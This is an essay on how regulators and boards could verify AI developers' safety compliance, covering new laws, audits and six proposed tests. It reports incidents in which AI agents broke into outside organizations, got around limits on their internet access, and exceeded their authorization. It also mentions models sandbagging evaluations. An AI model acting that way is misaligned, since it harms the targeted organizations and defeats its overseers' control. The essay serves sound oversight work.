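On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to verification.

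The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether they have substantially complied, which includes following the framework. The auditor's report must describe any material departure and the developer's reasons for it, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

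This checks conduct, but the developer still writes most of the standard, so an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had kept every promise in a weak framework.

The arrangement also keeps part of the conflict of interest that made the old audits in Gujarat unreliable, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a favorable report, but the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. Illinois requires none of the remedies from the Gujarat experiment, such as assigning auditors at random. It also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can keep the same auditor, whereas Gujarat's old system allowed only three.

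The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, though, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some secrecy makes sense, since a file on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But an auditor without notes or copies may have trouble defending an unwelcome finding later.

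The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Even if officials request the report, the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how. An official statement in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes the standards as the first in the nation. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

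AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarizes an earlier version of the bill, which included a ban on conflicts of interest and a role for the state in handling reports of auditors' misconduct. In an analysis of another early version, the California State Assembly explained that the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". Such a registry of auditors could exclude dishonest ones, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the least demanding auditor on the list or hiring none.

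SB 813 may go further toward checking risk. Before the bill passed, the California State Assembly described a plan for a state commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would include criteria for the safety, reliability and security of a system in operation. An auditor applying it would have to examine how the system behaves, so a well-written framework alone wouldn't be enough to pass.

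### Europe looks at the model

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the research organization METR for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

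Signatories commit to having qualified outside evaluators test each new frontier model, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators should have adequate resources and access, which may include access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out if someone gets around the refusal. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release.

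CSIS notes that a developer can skip outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The developer presumably decides, at least at first, whether either exception applies. Even with these exceptions, companies argued that the requirement exceeded the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

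The European Commission has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026. It can ask developers for information and for access to their models so it can evaluate them, and it can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. The powers are too new for their effect to be clear.

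In the United States, federal testing of AI models remains voluntary. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. These tests can show what a model can do, but a company that has only volunteered for testing can release the model whatever the result.

### The White House accord

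On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are similar to the parts of a compliance program that the Sentencing Guidelines list, and a company could have all three without changing any decision about a model.

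In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS cites a tracker that grades how well the companies have kept them. Anthropic received a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. Only part of what companies do is visible to outsiders, so the grades may partly reflect how much each company publishes. Even so, they give little reason to assume that a company that signs a commitment will keep it.

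| Rule | What it mainly checks | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A framework exists; following it is also a duty | Developer | Attorney General | Published documents, incident reports, risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Developer, though the regulator can add rules | Financial services department, Attorney General | Similar documents, in more detail |
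| Illinois SB 315 | The developer follows its framework | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer, Attorney General | Auditor: internal materials. State: redacted report |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly whether the model is dangerous | The Code's drafters, with much left to the developer | Outside evaluators, European Commission | Documents and the model |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors are fit to audit | State | State agency | Auditors' registrations, misconduct reports |
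| White House accord | Controls exist | Signatories, within a short outline | External auditor, board committee | No legal right of access |

### Does a framework earn leniency?

The three state laws don't offer a fixed penalty reduction for a good framework, whereas the Sentencing Guidelines offer one for an effective compliance program. The state laws require developers to have a framework, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A false statement about risk, or about following the framework, isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and the accord has no legal penalties to reduce. A developer that committed a federal crime could still ask prosecutors for credit under the Evaluation guidance.

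Europe comes closest to giving compliance credit. Kodama and Chen quote official guidelines under which developers that haven't signed the Code may face more requests for information and access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A developer gets the lighter scrutiny for signing, before anyone knows whether it will keep its commitments, so this could also reward the appearance of compliance. But the Commission can later ask to examine the model.

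### What the break-ins showed

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

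These dates are evidence that OpenAI's controls were inadequate that month. The controls didn't contain the agents, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it. Prosecutors treat early detection as a strong sign that a compliance program works, and OpenAI's monitoring would not have met that standard. But one break-in can't show how often the controls failed, because the number of similar tests that ended without trouble isn't public. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its own framework or that another developer's controls would have contained the agents.

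Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Someone checking documents would have counted those tests in Anthropic's favor, even though they led to the breaches, because testing models for dangerous abilities is a central part of a safety framework.

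More than three months passed between the earliest tests and the announcement. Anthropic may have been slow to notice the breaches or slow to disclose them, and the dates alone don't establish which. The detection effect also makes developers hard to compare. A developer that rechecks its old tests will find breaches that another never looks for, so one with nothing to announce may have safer tests or may not have checked.

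Another case raises the question of whom a developer has to tell. OpenAI learned of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but didn't tell the Australian government until weeks later. The delay is evidence about how OpenAI handled notification, not about how well it prevents or detects such access. A slow investigation, legal caution or the lack of a clear procedure might have caused the delay. A regulator would need OpenAI's internal messages from those weeks to find out.

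The new state laws might not have required a faster report. All three define a *critical safety incident* narrowly:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

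An AI agent could break into a company or a government portal without meeting any of these definitions. When an incident does meet one, the developer normally reports it to the state. These laws do not require the developer to tell the affected organization, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. The European Code is broader. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and later explain its root cause.

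The narrow definition will also limit what the public learns. California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymized information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027. It could report none for a year like 2026 even if models had broken into systems.

### What the pauses and the shelved release showed

The incidents interrupted OpenAI's work. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, described a two-week pause in the training that was meant to prepare the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it stopped another run after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and it paused other training and some uses of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the September pause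 to an incident on September 20. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

A compliance program that existed only on paper would rarely delay work this expensive, so the pauses are evidence that safety concerns influenced decisions at OpenAI. But the pauses followed failures, so they are little evidence of how well the company prevents failures. How much they helped depends on what changed before training resumed. The September incident came less than a month after the August hold ended. OpenAI might not have fixed the underlying problem, or its improved monitoring might have caught the next escape sooner. An outsider could begin to tell which by finding out who noticed the agent and how long that took.

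The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorization in internal tests. A shelved release is much like the abandoned deals that prosecutors look for when they judge a compliance program. By this account, testers found a fault before customers had the model, and people with the power to stop the release did so.

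This shows that a safety finding can change a decision at OpenAI, but not that the company's written framework was the reason. A developer with no framework could have made the same choice. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by late September, and another public incident would have damaged the company. Customers might also have disliked a model that went beyond its instructions.

One decision also doesn't show how often safety findings stop a release. If a developer's tests had raised serious concerns about ten releases and it had stopped only one, the news would look the same as if only that release had a problem. To judge the program, a board would need to know about the other cases too, including who overruled the testers and why.

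### When the developer changes its own rules

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

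There is a serious argument for the change. If only the careful developers pause, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up no safer. Withdrawing a promise that a developer doesn't expect to keep also informs the public better than leaving it in place. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing means giving up a lot, and a developer would give up the most in a close race. An exception for close races therefore removes much of the promise's value.

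SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. New York and Illinois use the same rule. The law can therefore penalize a developer for breaking a commitment, but not for withdrawing the commitment beforehand. Publication at least lets outsiders compare the versions and ask why the developer dropped a commitment.

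*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31 of that year, reports that Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. This was more caution than the February framework alone might have suggested. But these were limited pauses after known failures, and they don't show whether Anthropic would stop developing a model while a competitor was close behind.

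## Tests a regulator or board could run on an AI developer

The public knows about the training pauses of 2026 mainly because the developers announced them. Measuring how often a safety program changes a developer's decisions requires evidence from inside the company, including the cases it would rather not announce. A board can demand that evidence now, while most regulators would need more legal power to get it.

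Serious incidents are too rare for a count of them to reveal much, although counting them would be simpler. Suppose a developer has made 30 releases without a serious incident. If each release carried a 10 percent risk, the developer would still have a clean record about 4 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). At a 5 percent risk, it would have one about one time in five. By the usual 95 percent standard, the clean record rules out only rates above roughly 10 percent per release. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 clean releases, and by then the earliest models would be poor evidence about the next one. The calculation also assumes that somebody noticed every incident.

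Six other tests avoid this problem because they use events that happen more often or that a tester can create. The tests adapt methods researchers have proposed or used for ordinary compliance programs.

### What happened to the safety findings

The board can ask for a list of every safety finding from the past year and whether each one changed a training or release decision. A finding might be a test in which a model helped with a cyberattack, or a researcher's objection to a planned release. The developer might have responded by delaying the release, adding a safeguard or narrowing the release. Internal auditors who report to the board should compile the list from the original test records and messages, because a summary by the product team may leave out objections that the team overruled.

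The overall share of findings that led to a change can mislead. Suppose the developer recorded 200 findings and 60 of them (30 percent) changed something, but only one of the 12 serious findings changed a decision. The developer is then fixing small problems and ignoring most of the large ones. That would point to a paper program, especially if acting on the other 11 would have reduced revenue or caused delays. A low overall share is weaker evidence, because a developer that tests widely will record many minor findings.

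A developer could raise its share of findings that led to changes by logging trivial faults that take an hour to fix, grading serious findings as minor, or attributing delays to safety tests when they had other causes. The board can define the severity grades before the year starts and have an outsider regrade a random sample of findings without knowing how the developer responded. For each claimed change, the outsider should also look for a record of the plan from before the finding.

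The same list should include findings by *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if the findings barely influence decisions.

### Who granted the exceptions

A developer under deadline pressure will sometimes want to release a model before finishing a required step. The board asks for a log of every exception and override, with the rule, the reason, the date, and who requested and approved it. An auditor then groups the entries by the approver's seniority.

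The auditor should look for rules that hold only until a senior person wants to break them. Senior approval alone isn't a bad sign, since a sensible framework may reserve the most serious exceptions for the chief executive. Suppose safety managers handled 40 requests for exceptions and refused 25, while vice presidents handled 15 and refused none. The vice presidents may have received better requests. But if a safety manager had already refused ten of those 15, employees have learned to keep asking until someone says yes. Approvals dated after the release and temporary exceptions that never end are also warning signs.

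An empty exception log means either that the developer followed its rules or that it failed to record violations. An auditor can find out which by picking releases at random and checking when each required step took place. If the developer finished an evaluation two days after the release that depended on it, and the log doesn't list an exception, the log is incomplete.

Executives can keep the log short by approving exceptions over the phone. They can also rewrite the framework just before a release so that the release no longer needs an exception. The auditor should review late changes to the framework along with the exceptions.

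### Planting known faults

For a seeded test, the testers could plant several kinds of harmless fault in the developer's reporting and review systems:

- A safety report whose summary omits a dangerous result that appears in the appendix.
- A simulated log in which an AI agent reaches a computer outside its permitted network.
- A release file without a required signature.

An outside team should choose which faults to plant and when. Before the team starts, a board committee should approve in writing what the team may plant, who can stop the test, and how the team will remove each false record before anyone uses it in a real decision or reports it to a government. Nobody should switch off a real safeguard as part of the test.

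*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions a milder version, in which reviewers run through the response to an incident with the staff. A rehearsal can show whether staff know the procedure, but a covert fault also tests whether they would notice a problem, because in a rehearsal they already know that something is wrong.

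Suppose the team plants 20 faults and the staff catch and report 14, or 70 percent. With so few faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46 to 88 percent. If the staff catch 18 of 20 the next year, the board still can't be confident that they have improved, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in four if the true rate had not changed. If the team planted 100 faults and the staff caught 70, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 79 percent.

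The kind of fault that people miss may be more informative than the total, because a low score alone may only mean that the staff are overworked or badly trained. If reviewers catch all ten missing signatures but only four of ten hidden test results, they are checking forms without reading them. In a paper program, several people could also notice a fault without anyone who has the power to act hearing about it.

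Managers can game the test by choosing easy faults or warning the staff. Staff who know that tests happen may dismiss a real incident as a drill, so the developer needs a rule that everyone treats an alarm as real until the testers say otherwise. If AI models review the logs, the testers also have to consider whether the models can recognize an artificial case.

### Running the evaluations again

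A regulator or board could have an outside evaluator repeat a random sample of the developer's own safety tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the most advanced developers that include such repeat tests, which they expect to reveal cherry-picked results.

The evaluator needs a list of every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned or left out of its published reports. The evaluator itself chooses a sample of these tests and reruns them with the same model version and settings. Scores vary somewhat from run to run, so both sides should agree in advance on how large a difference matters.

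Honest errors should fall in both directions. If 16 of 20 repeats of the developer's tests found more dangerous ability than it had reported, the developer may have chosen the more reassuring runs, because chance alone would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 170 times. The evaluator can then test the model again with its own methods, but a higher score may only mean that the evaluator is better at drawing out what the model can do.

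The sample should include models that the developer hasn't released. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research notes that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, and argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a test of the finished model can't prevent a break-in during development.

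A developer could cheat by giving the evaluator a safer version of the model than the one it uses, or by training the model on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the two versions and want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. Some models may also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. And if the original test was too easy to reveal a danger, repeating it without cheating won't reveal the danger either.

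### How long bad news takes to travel

For each incident, an auditor records when it began, when a person or monitoring system first detected it, when someone with the power to stop the work learned of it, and when the affected organization or the authorities heard about it. The auditor should take these times from system logs and messages, because whoever writes an incident report may choose a start time that makes the response look faster.

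Delays at different stages have different causes. A long delay before anyone notices an incident suggests weak monitoring. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended. A delay between noticing and escalation may mean that employees are afraid to report bad news or don't know whom to tell. The company may be slow to notify outsiders because its lawyers are cautious. One slow case proves little, but if executives usually act only after an outsider discovers the problem, the internal reporting system is probably failing.

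Developers can shorten these times on paper by calling something an "anomaly" for weeks and dating its discovery from the day they reclassify it as an incident. Averages can also hide delays. Suppose eight of ten incidents reached executives within two days, while two that employees noticed in the spring still hadn't reached them by December. An average of the completed cases would leave out those two and come to two days or less. The auditor should therefore report the age of every open case.

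A board can check how promptly an AI developer notifies outside organizations affected by an incident by asking those organizations when they heard about it. But the board should be careful about setting a strict deadline for notification, because employees may delay opening a case until they are ready to report it.

### Whether employees speak up

An outside firm can test the developer's internal reporting channels much as it would test a corporate hotline, with the board's permission to follow each test report to the end. One report might allege that a manager removed a worrying result from a model's safety summary. The firm should check whether the accused manager can see the complaint and whether anyone independent investigates it. A polite reply without an investigation would be typical of a paper program. California requires large developers to share such reports with their directors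 at least quarterly, so a test report that hasn't reached any director after three months is evidence that the channel isn't working. The firm should vary the style and subject of its reports so that staff can't recognize them and give them special treatment.

The board also needs a survey to learn whether real employees would dare to use the channel. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees answer, and 90 percent of them, or 540 people, say they could raise a safety concern without suffering for it. The share of all 1,000 employees who believe this could be anywhere from 54 percent, if the 400 who didn't answer would all have said no, to 94 percent, if they would all have said yes.

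The survey firm can narrow this range by contacting a random sample of the 400. If half of that sample say they feel safe, the estimate for the whole company falls to 74 percent. To avoid exposing anyone, the firm keeps the list of respondents separate from the answers and gives the developer neither. It should also compare response rates between teams. If 80 percent of the company answers but only 30 percent of the people who test new models do, the board should find out why before it trusts the average.

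Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about confidentiality agreements, or have pay that depends on the company's success, according to Homewood and colleagues. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, the results of an employee survey run by OpenAI itself that month would have been hard to interpret.

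Managers can also inflate the results by pressing their teams to answer favorably or by changing the questions each year. The outside firm should therefore control the wording and timing.

### What a board can order and what needs a law

Directors can order all six tests because they have authority over the company's managers. They can get existing records within weeks, but tests that don't rely on those records need some preparation.

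| Test | What a board can do | What a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that changed decisions | Order the records at once | Power to demand internal test records and messages |
| Exceptions and overrides | Order the log at once, or start one | The same, plus interviews with the people who approved them |
| Seeded faults | Authorize an outside team under written limits | Explicit power to test covertly, or the developer's consent |
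| Repeated evaluations | Hire an evaluator and give it access | Access to models, including unreleased ones |
| Incident times | Order the logs at once | Power to demand logs; it can ask affected organizations without one |
| Test reports and surveys | Hire an outside firm | Power to follow reports inside the company and contact employees privately |

Existing laws provide some of the access these tests require. The European Commission can demand information and access to models, which should cover most of the records and the repeated evaluations. From 2028, Illinois will give auditors access to internal materials that could include the exceptions log. California's and New York's laws mainly give officials documents that the developer has written. Covert testing needs the clearest legal authority, because a government that planted false records in a company's systems without permission would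 risk a lawsuit.

A board may not want to order these tests, because the results could embarrass the executives it works with and help shareholders in court. Delaware's duty of oversight doesn't require directors to test their reporting system this thoroughly. Legal powers to require the tests therefore matter most at developers whose directors would prefer not to know the results.

### Existing proposals for outside review

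Homewood and colleagues propose that outsiders hired by developers check the developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. They distinguish this *compliance review* from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. When they wrote, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to compliance reviews.

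Under the more rigorous method, a reviewer turns each promise into specific controls and tests a random selection of them. In one example, a developer has promised to keep its argument for a model's safety accurate after release. The controls include assigning two people to monitor that argument and reviewing possible threats every quarter. Such controls make a vague promise easier to check, but a developer could pass the first one by naming two people who do no monitoring. The reviewer would also have to ask what the two people had found and what happened next.

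An outside review of an AI developer's compliance could take one of three forms. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads public statements, organization charts and board minutes. The developer announces that a review took place, but it doesn't have to delay anything, whatever the firm finds. A developer whose compliance program exists only on paper could easily pass. In the middle version, the reviewers also read internal procedures and approval emails and interview staff, and the developer agrees to hold back certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. Only the most comprehensive version routinely includes system logs and technical tests.

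Homewood and colleagues recommend yearly reviews for the two higher levels, but warn that a regular schedule may produce "review-time behavior", where employees follow the rules only while the reviewer is there. Holding a review before each major release would at least make employees most careful when the risk is highest.

Brundage and colleagues want to audit the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decisions. An audit of the main product can be accurate and still miss a more dangerous model that only employees use. It can also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives a model a new tool, so they want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

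| Level | Length | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
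| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's evaluations and read its release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions, so they could do much of the work in the six tests. They would have a good chance of exposing a program that had deteriorated through neglect. A developer that set out to deceive them could still succeed, because auditors at this level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The higher levels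 address deception, but they weren't technically feasible when the proposal was published.

The research organization RAND looked at the question of who should enforce the rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security rules in fields such as nuclear power, health care and card payments, and sketched three models for AI:

- *Government standards.* A federal agency sets mandatory rules for high-risk developers, inspects them and tries to break into their systems. This needs an act of Congress.
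- *Approval for federal use.* Developers that want to sell to federal agencies pass an outside security audit. The government could introduce this through its purchasing rules.
- *Industry certification.* A consortium of developers sets standards and expels members that break them. This needs no law, but developers can decline to join.

They also describe self-regulation with government help, which they expect to achieve the least security. Their case studies give some support for outside checks. Officials enforcing the US law on health records relied at first on organizations' self-assessments, and found widespread violations when they began auditing a sample. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

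But outside checks can also be superficial. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle card payments missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Mitch and colleagues rate government standards highest for security based on the standards' design, but they had too little public data to say which of the existing systems produced the best security. Their models mainly concern theft and misuse of AI systems, so a developer could meet the standards and still ignore its own safety findings.

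### Confidentiality and access

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since a reviewer may see weaknesses that an attacker could use. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading sensitive files on the developer's premises, on computers that record which files are opened. Companies do something similar in mergers, where a separate "clean team" sees secrets that the buyer's managers aren't allowed to see. Most of the six tests don't require access to a model's weights, so secrecy is a stronger reason to limit what auditors publish than to limit what they examine.

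A developer can also use confidentiality to keep evaluators away from embarrassing evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four organizations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

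OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's pledge. Under these limits, an evaluator could test a claim about a model but would struggle to find an exception that an executive had granted in a private message.

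### Cost and the shortage of auditors

California's law has an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest developer it covers 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the estimates exclude the cost of a delayed release, which could be far higher. The expense is a stronger objection for small developers, which have fewer people to answer an auditor's questions.

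Finding qualified people to run these tests may be harder than paying them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on specialized safety evaluation of frontier AI. They counted roughly 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Large accounting firms have far more people but little experience with frontier models, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing them with specialist evaluators.

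Some of the six tests don't need scarce experts. An ordinary auditor can compare the date of an approval with the date of a release, or find out when an executive first heard of an incident. Specialists could then concentrate on repeating evaluations and designing realistic faults. Regulators would also need enough staff. The US health department has had as few as 60 investigators to enforce a health-records law that covers more than a million organizations, according to Mitch and colleagues.

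### Auditors whom the developer pays

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture may do honest work, but a harsh finding could put that joint business at risk as well as its evaluation fee.

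More than 100 researchers and others had warned against this kind of arrangement on September 18, 2026, in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers, accept no payment that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. That would remove the fee, but a nonprofit would still need the developer's permission to study its next model.

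Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues list these options without choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat trial provides some, but it didn't test central payment alone. A levy that still let developers choose their auditors might therefore achieve much less than the trial did.

### Auditing without settled standards

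Auditors also lack an agreed standard. Brundage and colleagues concede that no sufficiently detailed criteria are generally accepted. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* points out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Vaguely worded frameworks add to the problem.

Apollo proposes checking particular claims. If a developer states that its monitors cover every internal use of its models, for example, an evaluator would look for uses they miss. These checks can start before anyone agrees on general standards. The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the claims, because it could offer only those it is sure an evaluator will confirm.

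The six tests mostly concern facts, such as whether an approval came before a release or whether anyone reported a planted fault. Auditors can establish these facts without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A regulator would still need a standard before it could penalize a developer for catching only 70 percent of planted faults. A board can set its own minimum, preferably before the first test so that the results don't influence the choice.
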